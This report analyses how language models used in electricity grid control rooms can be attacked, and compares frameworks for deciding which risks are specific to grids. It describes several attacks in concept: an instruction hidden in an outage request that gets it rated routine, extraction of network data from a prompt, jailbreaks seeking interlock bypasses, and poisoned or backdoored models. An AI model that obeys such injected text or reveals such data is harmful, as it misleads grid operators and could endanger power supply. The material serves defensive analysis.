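# Security risks of large language models in electricity grid operation

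## How a grid is operated and where language models are used

A large language model (language model for short), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, or calls to software tools, in response to a prompt. Since about 2024, grid operators, their software suppliers and government laboratories have been trying out language models for running electricity grids. The models read outage requests, sort alarms and answer questions about the network, and in research prototypes they choose switching operations. They have the same weaknesses here as in other uses. A user can get a model to break its rules, a model can follow instructions contained in a document, and it can reveal confidential material to the wrong person. The harm this can do to a grid depends on how operators control the equipment and how directly the model can influence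 that control.

### What a control room does

Power lines store no electricity, so power plants must produce what customers are using from second to second. The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz in North America and 50 in most of the rest of the world, shows whether supply matches demand. If demand exceeds supply, the generators' rotors slow and the frequency falls. If it falls far enough, power plants disconnect to avoid damage, which worsens the shortage. Texas came close to that in the storm of February 2021. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) reports that demand reached 69 gigawatts, compared with a figure of 67 gigawatts for an extreme winter peak. Operators had to order utilities to cut off customers to keep the frequency up.

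Operators also keep the current in every line and transformer below what the equipment can carry, and keep voltages close to their nominal values. Engineers express voltage as a fraction of nominal, called per unit (pu), so 1.05 pu is 5% above nominal. Because a storm or a fault can disconnect a line without warning, operators run the grid so that it would survive the loss of any single element, a rule called N-1. When something fails, they reroute power and restore service to customers. On June 6, 2026, a fire put a line out of service in Idaho Power's area, and the regional coordinator declared a transmission emergency, according to CAISO's *RC West Oversight Committee Q3 Public Session* (2026).

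That coordinator, RC West, belongs to the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs the grid for about 80% of California's demand. CAISO's *Key Statistics* (2026) reports that the system has about 26,000 circuit miles of transmission lines and serves 32 million consumers, and that RC West oversees 25 balancing authorities (the bodies that match supply and demand in an area) and 40 transmission operators.

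Operating a grid is getting harder. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports 25 highest-level emergency alerts, which signal an actual shortage of energy, in North America in 2023, up from 6 in 2017. Part of the difficulty comes from distributed energy resources (DER), the small generators and batteries, such as rooftop solar, that connect to local networks. They send power back toward the substation, and operators often cannot monitor them individually or switch them. Utilities get some of the missing information from advanced metering infrastructure (AMI), which consists of smart meters and the network that reads them. Many smart meters can also disconnect a customer remotely, so this network carries commands as well as readings.

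### From a sensor to a command

When demand is low on a spring night, lightly loaded lines push voltage up. The voltage reading from a 230-kilovolt busbar (the conductors in a substation where several lines meet) might then be 1.06 pu, about 244 kilovolts, which is over the limit of 1.05 pu.

An instrument transformer scales the voltage down to a level that electronics can handle. A remote terminal unit, a small computer in the substation, converts the scaled voltage into a number. Every few seconds, the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects measurements and sends commands to equipment, fetches that number along with thousands of others. If the reading is outside its limit, SCADA raises an alarm on the operator's screen. SCADA also sends the reading to the energy management system, a set of programs that calculate the condition of the whole network.

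The first of those calculations is state estimation. A control center never has a complete and consistent set of readings: meters drift, links fail, and numbers arrive at slightly different moments. The unknowns, written x, are the voltage magnitude and phase angle at every busbar. Once those are known, the laws of circuits give every flow. For each reading zᵢ the program has a formula hᵢ(x) for what the meter ought to show if x were true, and a figure σᵢ for the meter's typical error. It searches for the x that makes this sum as small as possible:

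J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Accurate meters therefore affect the estimate more than less accurate ones. If two equally accurate meters at either end of a short line read 402 and 398 megawatts, and losses are negligible, the estimate is 400. If the first meter's typical error is half the second's, its reading counts four times as much and the estimate becomes 401.2. The program then checks the difference between each reading and its estimated value, zᵢ − hᵢ(x), and discards a reading if the difference is too large to be ordinary error. This catches a broken meter, but false readings that agree with one another can pass.

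A second program uses the estimated state to simulate the loss of each line and generator in turn, recalculating the flows to check whether the N-1 rule still holds. The operator now has an alarm, an estimate that confirms it, and a list of what could go wrong next. Kroposki describes the next step using psychologist Gary Klein's account of how experts decide under time pressure. The operator recognizes a similar past case, tries the remembered remedy in a simulation, and acts. Here the remedy might be to disconnect a capacitor bank, a device that raises voltage. The operator selects its breaker on the screen and confirms, and SCADA sends the command to the remote terminal unit. The breaker opens, and a few seconds later the next reading is 1.03 pu.

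Automatic equipment handles faster dangers. When lightning strikes a line, a protective relay opens the breakers within a fraction of a second, without involving a person or the control center. No one proposes giving that job to a language model. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should take over much of dispatchers' work, but describes them as useful on timescales of minutes to days.

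In that range, the bottleneck is how fast operators can read. Kroposki puts a flood of alarms at 1,000 an hour. Choi, Jain and colleagues report that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) reliability standards for the continent's bulk grid ran to 1,926 pages, not counting regional or company procedures. This makes a program that reads quickly and answers in plain English appealing.

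### Office networks and operational technology

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Information technology (IT) covers email, billing and document systems. An OT failure can open a breaker, whereas the harm from an IT failure is lost money and data. Engineers usually describe how these systems are arranged using the Purdue model, which divides them into levels. The model originated at Purdue University in the 1990s, and government agencies also use it in their December 2025 joint guidance on AI in OT.

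| Level | Contents | Examples on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The physical process | Lines, transformers, breakers, sensors |
| 1 | Devices that measure and act on it | Protective relays, remote terminal units |
| 2 | Local supervision | Operator screens and computers in a substation |
| 3 | Operation of the whole site or region | SCADA servers and the energy management system |
| 4 | Business systems | Outage scheduling, work orders, billing |
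| 5 | Enterprise network | Email, web services, links to the internet and cloud |

Some utilities place SCADA at level 2. Rooftop solar fits the scheme badly because many inverters connect over the internet to their manufacturer's servers. The most important boundary is between levels 3 and 4, where utilities put firewalls and a buffer zone so that office computers cannot reach control equipment directly. Information still crosses this boundary. If a scheduling system at level 4 wrongly marks a maintenance request as harmless and the reviewers agree, someone will later take a line out of service. A language model's level is therefore only a first indication of what it can affect.

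The boundary also affects where developers run their models. According to Kroposki, the NERC CIP standards, the mandatory cybersecurity rules for the North American bulk power system, currently allow no cloud service in control rooms. However, Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, pointed to demonstrated ways of building cloud-based control-room software that complies. Most of the tools described below can run on the operator's or the supplier's own machines, which keeps grid data away from an outside model provider but does not protect against harmful text inside an ordinary document.

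### What a language model receives

If an operator asks an assistant which voltage alarms at one substation need attention, the model receives more than the question. Its input starts with the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions about the assistant's job and limits. The software then adds passages it has looked up in manuals or past records, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The operator's question comes next, followed by any results from tools, such as a table of alarms from a database.

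All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers put markers between the parts, and models are trained to give the system prompt more weight than a retrieved document, but this learned tendency can fail. The model has to work out what counts as an instruction from the same text that holds the data. A properly built database system keeps commands separate from stored data, so text entered as a customer's name cannot run as a command that deletes a table.

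Older automatic controllers do not have this problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward) takes in a fixed list of measurements, each with a set data type, so it cannot take a sentence as input. They argue that once a language model reads reports as evidence, natural language becomes a new control channel, and operators have to ask where an order came from.

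A language model on its own only writes text. To give it tools, a developer lists functions in the prompt that the model can request, such as "run a power-flow calculation" or "fetch the latest alarms". When the model writes a request in the agreed format, an ordinary program runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. A model that works in this loop over several steps is called an agent. In the PNNL design that Khuhro describes, agents call conventional power-flow programs through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The agents look for overloaded lines and voltage violations, then rerun the N-1 analysis on the action they recommend.

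Tools make a model's arithmetic far more dependable because a physics program does the calculations. But they also let a model's error take effect without a person acting on it, unlike a wrong answer in a chat window, because the surrounding program runs the tool call. If the tool sends commands to equipment, only that program's permission checks can stop a wrong call.

Three weaknesses follow from this design, and each has a plain grid example.

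A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give responses its developer trained it not to give. Someone with a stolen operator login might use one to get a control-room assistant to explain how to bypass a safety interlock.

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though it comes from someone with no authority to instruct the model. The injection is indirect when the text is in a document or message that the model reads. For example, a contractor's maintenance request might contain a line that causes the model to rate the request as routine.

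Data leakage happens when a model's answers, or the systems around the model, reveal information to someone who has no right to see it. For example, a utility's customer chatbot might reveal other households' meter readings because its software had included them in the prompt.

### Uses in rising order of authority

The most basic use is sorting incoming reports, and a language model is already doing this. Before a utility or power plant takes equipment out for maintenance, it files an outage request, and someone has to check that the grid can spare the equipment. Khuhro reports that RC West receives more than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment every day, and that reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time per outage day. CAISO and its software supplier, Open Access Technology International (OATI), built a set of agents called Genie to help review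 them. Each night Genie goes through more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, checks them against models and past outages, and flags anomalies in a report for the morning.

Khuhro is an OATI vice president and had an incentive to present this favorably. The eight minutes and the 40 hours also measure different things, since people still review the requests afterwards. But Khuhro is summarizing a talk by CAISO's own Gopakumar Gopinathan and is definite that the system runs in production. In 2025 it was at an earlier stage. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, described a prototype whose suggestions would stay advisory, and CAISO's *2025 year in review* still called it a pilot.

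Much of the text that Genie reads comes from companies other than CAISO, which matters for security. Transmission owners, generation companies and utilities submit the requests. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* explains that one agent scans the requests and any free-form notes attached to them, and interprets them using CAISO's own dictionary of operational terms. OATI hosts the models in its own data centers, so CAISO's data stays on that network.

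A model that answers questions from grid data has somewhat more influence, because operators may rely on the answer without opening the source. One of Genie's agents answers questions about operating procedures and historical data, with citations. aLLarMa, from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that works with utilities, focuses more narrowly on answering questions. An operator types a question in plain English, such as a request for all voltage alarms in a given hour, and gets back a table, a diagram of the equipment concerned and a written explanation. According to EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), the design keeps operational data apart from the language model and so eliminates invented answers. But the model presumably has to receive some of the results to explain them, and it could explain them badly. aLLarMa is on trial, and anyone can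 test it on a public website, where an early version covered a single substation. A 2026 update added basic suggested actions, which moves it toward giving advice.

eGridGPT was designed from the start to advise operators. Choi, Jain and colleagues, mostly at the US laboratory now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, presented it in 2024 as the first research effort to bring language models into control-room decisions. In their design, the model analyzes procedures, suggests actions and tries them on a network twin, a software model of the grid used to calculate what an action would do before anyone takes it. The operator decides what to do because, they say, eGridGPT cannot be held legally accountable and cannot carry out its own suggestions. eGridGPT is still a prototype. In their worked example, which was much more modest than the design, a small open model, Mistral 7B, matched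 equipment names between the grid model that operators use in real time and the one that planners use.

The same laboratory has since built an alarm tool on it, the SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool (SEA-IT), and this one proposes actions. In Kroposki's example, an operator notices something odd and instructs the tool to check the alarms and run simulations. The tool finds that several substations have stopped sending measurements and prompts the operator to approve restarting the communication link. It then finds overloaded lines and prompts for approval to rerun the power-flow calculation. Finally, with frequency falling, it prompts for approval to redispatch automatic generation control, the system that continually adjusts power plants' output. The operator answers each prompt with a single letter for yes or no, although the second action only repeats a calculation and the third changes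 generators' output. An operator tired from handling many alarms could easily answer all three equally quickly. According to Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, SEA-IT had funding from the US Department of Energy and was running on an on-premises model by June 2026. Neither Choi nor Kroposki names a utility that operates its grid with it.

Agents that take actions themselves exist in papers and simulations. Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, found five grid-specific agents in the public literature as of June 2026. Four can command a simulator to change the state of a test grid and rerun the calculation. One, Grid-Agent, uses batteries, switches or load cuts to deal with violations on test networks of 14 to 69 busbars, whereas a real transmission operator may have 10,000.

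Tsybina and colleagues then built a typical agent of this kind and gave it planning problems at six levels of difficulty. With an OpenAI model, it solved the two easiest levels in all ten attempts, on grids of 100 and 1,000 busbars. With a DeepSeek model, it solved the easiest level in only five of ten attempts. In the other five, it left out part of the load, noticed the mistake and asked for a corrected calculation, but a flaw in the software made it return the old, wrong results from storage. From the third level up, where the agent had to test what happens when equipment fails, it produced no results with either model. On larger grids, the calculation software failed before the models' abilities could be tested, and a later version has fixed part of that problem. These failures occurred in one piece of software at one stage of its development, and better tools will probably soon let agents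 solve harder problems. The stored-results flaw still matters, because even an agent that reasons correctly depends on what its tools return.

Zhang and colleagues rate the authority given to language models on a scale from A0 (no adoption) through A1 (read only) and A2 (advice) to A5, where an agent runs a whole operating cycle under supervision. CAISO's Genie is at about A2. They also argue that handing over only part of the cycle brings little benefit, so operators face a nearly all-or-nothing choice. CAISO's experience is some evidence against this, because Genie's users still seem to find it useful even though it doesn't issue commands or make decisions.

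### What grid operators have announced

Outside California, fewer uses of language models have been publicly announced than the research literature suggests. *Large Language Models integration in Smart Grids* (Madani, Tavasoli and colleagues, 2025) describes 30 uses as real-world applications, but many are only possibilities. In one of these, an operator would tell a model to favor the hospital district during a storm, and the model would turn that instruction into control commands. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, lists a forecasting tool and a detector of unusual market prices as its current uses of machine learning. It describes language models as an emerging technique, held back by scarce grid-specific training data, a lack of safety guardrails and cybersecurity risks.

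The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), whose grid serves 42 million people, announced a collaboration with Microsoft on January 6, 2026 (Global Transmission, *MISO and Microsoft collaborate on unified data platform*, 2026). Its stated aims include making decisions faster and predicting congestion (ESG Today, *Microsoft, MISO Partner to Modernize Grid for Increased Demand from Data Centers*). Conventional machine learning could serve those aims as well as a language model could.

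PNNL and Amazon's cloud division will test AI tools for operators in the laboratory's operations center, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. The Department of Energy is paying EPRI to develop an agent system for local distribution networks, one of 278 projects that POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* covered in July 2026. EPRI has also gathered more than 25 organizations, including MISO and NERC, to work out how to judge whether an AI tool is ready for operational use, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*.

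Announcements are an incomplete record of how utilities use AI, and regulators have begun to ask for a better one. On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report twice a year on what kinds of AI they use and how, with the first reports due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, asked for a similar review in October. His office knows that utilities there use AI, but the extent is not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

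## Criteria for separating grid-specific risks from general weaknesses

A language model has the same weaknesses in a grid control room as it does at a bank's help desk. A grid operator needs to know which of them become more dangerous on a grid or require a defense that a bank would not need. Researchers have approached this in two ways. One is to check whether each known weakness has a particular connection to grids. The other is to trace an attack from the point where it reaches the model to the damage it does, and identify the steps that depend on the grid. The two approaches lead to different conclusions about several weaknesses, including jailbreaks.

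### Ruan and colleagues' four threats

*Applying Large Language Models to Power Systems* (Ruan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an early list of the security threats that language models might bring to grids. The short article, published in *IEEE Transactions on Smart Grid* in 2024, contains no experiments. It assumes that a power company has trained a model further on its own data and that staff in many departments can query it.

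Ruan and colleagues describe a threat they call privacy invasion. Because so many people can use the model, an attacker who gains access could ask it about operating data, control strategies or security procedures. The answers could help the attacker prepare a false data injection attack, first described in 2009, in which falsified meter readings give operators a wrong picture of the grid. The false readings have to agree with one another to get past state estimation, and inventing them takes some knowledge of the grid's condition at the time. Outsiders have rarely been able to get that knowledge, but a model that answers questions about the grid might give it to them.

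As a defense, Ruan and colleagues suggest limiting the model's access to sensitive operating data, or altering the data so that it remains useful to staff but not to an attacker. They give no method for altering it, and one may be hard to find, because a line flow accurate enough for an operator to act on is probably accurate enough for an attacker too.

Deteriorated performance, in their terms, results from tampering. Someone might corrupt the training data so that the model learns something false, or change the finished model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. The company could then receive bad advice for a long time. They propose strict security at every stage from training to operation.

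A semantic divergence attack changes a question or an answer on its way between the operator and the model. In the article's example, a query about real-time load returns historical load. The two could differ widely on an unusually hot afternoon, and an operator who scheduled power plants using the historical figure might have too little generation. Ruan and colleagues want companies to validate the model's inputs and outputs.

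The last threat they describe is denial of service. An attacker can flood the model with requests, or send a few long, complicated ones that each use a lot of computing power. Such an attack would do the most harm in an emergency, when operators who have come to depend on the model need an answer quickly. It could also distract them from a more serious attack elsewhere. Managing and monitoring traffic to the model would help.

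These threats follow the usual information security goals of keeping data confidential, correct and available, and a hospital could draw up almost the same list. Most of them involve the grid only in their consequences, when a wrong or missing answer affects how operators run it. Privacy invasion is more specific to the grid because it involves deceiving state estimation, which a bank does not have. But the article gives no rule for deciding what belongs on the list, and it mentions neither jailbreaks nor prompt injection by name.

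### How Li, Yang and Sun narrowed the field

In *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid* (2024, revised April 2025), Li, Yang and Sun started from known general weaknesses of language models and removed those they considered irrelevant to grids. The only earlier study of the subject they knew of was an article by Ruan and colleagues, which they criticized for offering no tests and no complete threat model, a description of who the attacker is and what they can do.

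They exclude jailbreaks because these affect every application of language models. They have in mind an attacker who gets around a model's restrictions to obtain sensitive content such as personal information.

Li and colleagues also exclude leaks through the company that provides the model. The provider of a service like ChatGPT may train later models on what its customers type, which could expose their data. Li and colleagues argue that grid applications should run in private or regulated clouds, where the privacy policies of the grid operator and the provider should protect the data.

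They also leave out unauthorized access to public models, because they consider it a matter for a utility's general network management that measures such as firewalls can deal with. They cite a source on managing ChatGPT traffic on a company network, so they seem to mean staff who use public chatbots without permission.

Li and colleagues keep the risks that follow from a change in who trains the model. Most earlier research on AI for grids assumed, usually without saying so, that trusted engineers had trained the model on reliable data such as smart-meter readings. Training a language model costs far too much for utilities to do it themselves, so they use one that somebody else has trained. Its parameters may lead to unexpected behavior when an attacker words an input carefully. Li and colleagues conclude that grids face two main risks, and they write a threat model for each.

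Bad data injection is their name for prompt injection that makes a grid application misread a report. The application takes in text from a public source, such as customers' reports of faults, and the attacker is an outsider who can alter that text. The attacker cannot see the model's output, but knows roughly what the application is for and what kind of answer it has to give. News articles or a utility's user agreement may reveal this much, and the rest is easy to guess. In their notation, the attack is:

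LLM(Manipulated Input | Prompt) → Wrong Output

"Prompt" here means the system prompt, which the attacker does not change. In the example given, the model classifies a blackout report as a thank-you letter. Under the threat model, the attacker cannot directly check whether the attack worked, although someone living nearby could presumably see whether a repair crew arrived.

Domain knowledge extraction means getting a model to reveal grid data that its prompt contains and that it was told to keep back. A utility might, for example, put details of its network into the prompt so that the model can answer particular questions about them, without wanting anyone to see the details themselves. In the same notation:

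LLM(Manipulated Input | Prompt) → Prompt

This attacker can send questions and read the answers, so they can reword a question until it succeeds. To begin, they need only a general idea of what the model does. Li and colleagues expect most attackers to be insiders, because good practice keeps sensitive information out of public models. An outsider could do the same if a utility misconfigured its customer chatbot and gave it access to data it should not have. Both kinds of attack worked on all five models the researchers tested.

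In both threat models, the language model only produces text, and harm occurs when an operator believes a wrong classification or an attacker reads something confidential. Neither threat model covers an agent that can send commands to equipment, so we can infer little from the exclusions about the more ambitious systems that researchers have since built.

### Testing the criteria

Li and colleagues do not state general criteria, but their reasons imply three questions:

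- Does the weakness arise from the way grids use the model?
- Does ordinary network security fail to cover it?
- Is it new compared with the AI that utilities trained for themselves?

A weakness belongs on the list if every answer is yes. Leaks through the provider are a special case, because their exclusion depends on where utilities are expected to run their models.

Prompt leakage is hard to classify using the question about grid use, because OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, treats it as a weakness of language-model applications in general. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* includes the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt reveals a daily transaction limit of $5,000. The 2026 edition of OWASP's top ten has an entry for "hidden context exposure" and still ranks prompt injection first, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security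 risks for LLM applications*. Both risks that Li and colleagues keep are therefore forms of a general weakness, just as jailbreaks are.

If domain knowledge extraction counts as grid-specific, and narrower than prompt leakage, because the attacker obtains grid data, then jailbreaks would have to count as grid-specific too. Someone who got a control-room assistant to explain how to bypass a safety interlock would be seeking information that a bank's chatbot does not have. The two attacks also work in much the same way, since in both someone who can talk to the model gets it to produce what it was supposed to refuse. They differ in a way unrelated to electricity, which is that the model's developer set the rule a jailbreak breaks in training, while the utility's software set the rule against extraction in the prompt.

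OWASP's advice also suggests that system prompt extraction may not need a special remedy. It tells developers never to treat the system prompt as a secret. If a leaked prompt does harm, the underlying mistake was putting sensitive data in it or relying on the model to decide who may see what. A utility would fix this as a bank would, by keeping the data in a system that checks permissions itself and passing the model only what the user is entitled to read.

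Whether ordinary network security covers a weakness depends on how the attacker gets in. Li and colleagues mention that someone could inject bad data by intercepting a message on its way to the utility. This is an ordinary security problem, and the usual defenses are encryption and authentication, which utilities should be using anyway. Those defenses don't stop harmful text written by the message's genuine sender, so bad data injected that way is a new problem. For example, the companies that file the outage requests CAISO's Genie reviews are authorized to do so, and a request could pass all the network checks and still contain an instruction to the model.

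*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term shadow AI for AI that people bring into their work without approval or records. In critical infrastructure, this could mean asking a public chatbot to help troubleshoot equipment or analyze an incident. A firewall can block the chatbot on the company's network, but it cannot stop an engineer from using it on a phone. Shadow AI also weakens the case for excluding leaks through the provider, because a utility that runs its official assistant on a private server may still lose data if an employee finds a public chatbot more useful.

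The comparison with older AI is the hardest to apply. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed attacks on machine learning that engineers had already developed for tasks such as forecasting demand and detecting electricity theft. Attackers could mislead those models too, by corrupting their training data or their inputs, but this was harder than misleading image classifiers. Changing a single pixel in one 2,000-by-1,000-pixel image could make a classifier mistake a red traffic light for a green one, whereas a single altered grid reading stands out because voltages and flows depend on one another.

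Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore set four conditions for an attack on grid machine learning. The false data has to get past human inspection and automatic error checks. The attacker has to calculate it quickly enough to use at the right moment. The data also has to obey physical laws, such as the rule that the total current flowing into a point equals the total flowing out. Finally, it has to change how the grid runs, because fooling the model achieves nothing by itself.

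I think the comparison should not rule out bad data injection, although on a strict reading it would, because misleading a model through its input is an old problem. An attacker who wants to mislead a demand forecast typically has to break into meters or communication links and then invent numbers that are physically possible, whereas misleading a model that reads reports only requires writing a sentence. Sentences don't have to obey the laws of physics, so the checks that made the older attack difficult don't help.

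Li and colleagues do not include tampering with the model among the risks they keep. This is odd, because their argument begins with the fact that utilities no longer train their own models, and somebody could alter a model before it arrives. *Large Language Models for Detecting Cyberattacks on Smart Grid Protective Relays* (2026) includes a warning that models from outside vendors may contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers, or may have learned from poisoned data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues point out that older grid AI also used some software from open-source websites, where an attacker could have planted a backdoor.

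Only privacy invasion on Ruan and colleagues' list meets these criteria, and it is close to domain knowledge extraction. Traffic management deals with flooding, encryption and authentication deal with changes to a message in transit, and poisoned training data was already a problem for older models. The criteria are useful for choosing a narrow research topic, which is what Li and colleagues needed, but less useful to a utility, which still has to deal with the attacks they exclude.

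### Path, target, consequence and remedy

To decide whether a risk is sector-specific, we can ask how the attacker's input reaches the model (the path), what the attacker is trying to obtain or influence (the target), what happens on the grid as a result (the consequence), and what would prevent the attack or limit the damage (the remedy). The risk is sector-specific if any of these answers depends on the model being used in grid operation.

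In the earlier example, a contractor's request contains a hidden instruction to rate the work as routine. The path is a notes field that an outside company fills in, and the target is the rating that the reviewers see. If they trust it, a line may go out of service when a neighboring line is already out, and the grid may no longer be able to survive another failure. The remedy is to recalculate the flows for every request, whatever rating the model gives. A bank could not use this remedy, because no physical calculation can show whether a customer's letter is honest.

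If a utility's customer chatbot tells one household what another owes, the path is a chat window, the target is a bill, the consequence is a breach of privacy, and the remedy is to verify the user's identity. All four could be the same at a phone company, so this is a general weakness.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) develops a more formal version of this approach for a hospital assistant. It divides each attack into preconditions (what has already gone wrong), execution (the attack itself) and impact. In its simplest example, an attacker wants patients' records. The precondition is control over the prompt's contents, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic, and the execution is prompt injection. The impact depends on the attacker's goal, so the same injection would have a different impact if it led to unsafe medical advice.

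Breaking attacks up this way also shows what each defense does. Stronger login checks make the precondition harder to meet, prompt filters make the execution harder, and restricting which records the model can read limits the damage. Nagaraja and Bahsi note that other sectors can use the method by substituting their own goals, assets and components. If a grid operator did that, the injection step would hardly change. The grid-specific parts would be who can send text to the model before that step and what the model's answer can affect after it. This may be why arguments over whether prompt injection is specific to grids don't get resolved.

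Nagaraja and Bahsi also cite some evidence against judging weaknesses one by one. Bahar and Wazan tried scoring individual attacks on language models with CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws, and found that the scores varied too little to be informative. Nagaraja and Bahsi avoid this problem by scoring whole paths. But they demonstrate this only on their hospital example, and where no recorded software flaw matches a step, the score depends on their own assumptions.

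Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, apply similar reasoning to the grid. In their hypothetical example, a transmission operator buys an assistant that draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the network's layout and vendor advisories. An attacker corrupts one of these sources or a model update. At a stressful moment, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired operator accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The action adds stress to neighboring systems. Other software reuses the same wrong information, which makes the problem harder to contain.

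A list of attack types would split this event into prompt injection, data poisoning, supply-chain compromise, misuse of the model and deception of the operator. Thapa and colleagues consider those labels useful but say they do not explain how a corrupted document became a problem for the whole system. To explain that, they examine what AI lets attackers do, how attackers get in, how a failure spreads, who is really in control, and how well the organization can respond. Their remedies include checking where a document came from, limiting what the assistant can do, and having a fallback procedure.

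The framework is meant for all critical infrastructure, so it cannot by itself show what is special about electricity. If we replaced the transmission operator with a water company, most of the example would still work. The switching action and the speed at which it takes effect are specific to the grid. When a line opens, its power moves almost at once to other lines, which may belong to a different company.

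Asking four questions can classify too many risks as grid-specific. Almost anything that goes wrong in a control room has some consequence for the grid, so a rule that requires only one grid-specific answer will rarely exclude anything there. Recording which answers depend on the grid is more informative. A utility can probably borrow its defense from other industries if only the consequence depends on the grid, but it will need power engineers if the remedy does too.

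### How the agencies tie AI risks to physical effects

Governments have taken a similar position in joint guidance on using AI in operational technology, which NSA (2025) announced on December 3, 2025. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, led the writing and worked with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

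The core of the guidance is a table of ten AI risks, their effects on OT and measures against them. Prompt injection appears only as an example under the heading of cybersecurity, where the listed effects include lost availability, threats to physical safety and a compromise that cascades from one system to another. Most of the other risks don't require an attacker. A model may become less accurate as conditions move away from its training data, which could make equipment less safe. It may raise false alarms, which distract operators and can cause unnecessary shutdowns. Operators who rely on it too much may overlook something the model missed, or forget how to run the equipment by hand.

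In their strongest judgment, which concerns reliability, CISA and ASD's ACSC write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because a model can make up a plausible but false answer. This advice applies even to a model that nobody has attacked, so better protection against jailbreaks or injection would not change it. They use "safety" to mean the prevention of physical harm to people and property. Deciding whether a breaker is safe to close while a crew is working on the line would clearly count as a safety decision, while summarizing the night's alarms would not. For the many decisions in between, they advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a human in the loop.

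According to the agencies, predictive machine learning is typically used at levels 0 to 3 of the Purdue model, and language models at the business levels, 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. For such cases, the agencies prefer designs in which the OT network pushes data out to the AI system without giving it lasting access in return. An attacker who took over the model could still produce bad advice but could not use the connection to reach equipment. The agencies also recommend logging the AI's actions under an identity separate from any person's and having a failsafe that returns the work to conventional automation or manual operation.

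The guidance also covers which data to protect. The agencies ask operators to protect engineering configuration data, such as network diagrams, asset inventories and logic diagrams, because it stays valuable to attackers for a long time. Measurements such as voltages normally go out of date quickly, but a model trained on them may retain traces of them for much longer. Stealing one afternoon's voltages gives an attacker much less than stealing the network diagram, so "data leakage" is too broad a category for deciding what to protect first.

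CISA and ASD's ACSC are more concerned than Li and colleagues about leaks through providers. They point out that some OT devices now have built-in AI and may need an internet connection to work. They advise operators to find out where the vendor hosts the model, whether it can run on the operator's premises, and whether the vendor may train on operating data, and to put the answers in a contract. A utility therefore has to negotiate a private and well-regulated arrangement rather than assume that it already has one.

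Like Thapa and colleagues' framework, the guidance covers far more than electricity, with examples that include dams, water treatment and traffic signals. A failsafe or a one-way data connection would be as useful at a waterworks as in a grid control room, so much of what distinguishes a grid from a bank applies to anyone who runs physical equipment. NIST, the US standards agency, is planning similarly broad advice. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposes a critical infrastructure supplement to NIST's general AI framework, covering matters such as predictable behavior, old equipment, and systems that fail gradually. It was only an outline as of April 2026. The remedies specific to electricity are mostly calculations, such as state estimation, the N-1 check and the network twin.

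### The same weaknesses under both approaches

Neither approach measures how large a risk is. A weakness found only in grids may be very unlikely to cause harm, while a general one, such as a stolen password, could do serious damage at any time. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 17 assessments of AI risk that federal agencies had prepared for the country's critical infrastructure and found that none measured both how likely an event was and how much harm it would do (*DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, 2024). The agencies had only 90 days to prepare the assessments. GAO asked the Department of Homeland Security to improve its instructions, but as of February 2026 the department had not finished and expected to need until March 2027.

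The table below is this report's own application of the two approaches, and no published study has tested its verdicts. In the second column, "stated" marks a verdict that Li and colleagues give explicitly, and "inferred" marks one that follows from their criteria. The third column lists the answers that depend on grid operation, and a single such answer makes a risk sector-specific. Following the path includes several weaknesses that the criteria exclude, but it leaves out the leaked household bill, which Li and colleagues' threat model for extraction would include.

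| Weakness | Verdict under the criteria of Li and colleagues | Answers that depend on the grid | Do the verdicts differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of a control-room assistant | Excluded (stated): affects all language models | Target, such as interlock procedures; consequence | Yes |
| Instruction hidden in a report or outage request | Kept (stated) | Path, target, consequence, remedy | No |
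| Extraction of network data from a prompt | Kept (stated) | Target; consequence, since it helps with false data injection | No |
| Customer chatbot reveals another household's bill | Kept (inferred), if the utility misconfigured the chatbot | None | Yes |
| Network data reaches a model provider or public chatbot | Excluded (stated): private clouds and firewalls should prevent it | Target, consequence | Yes |
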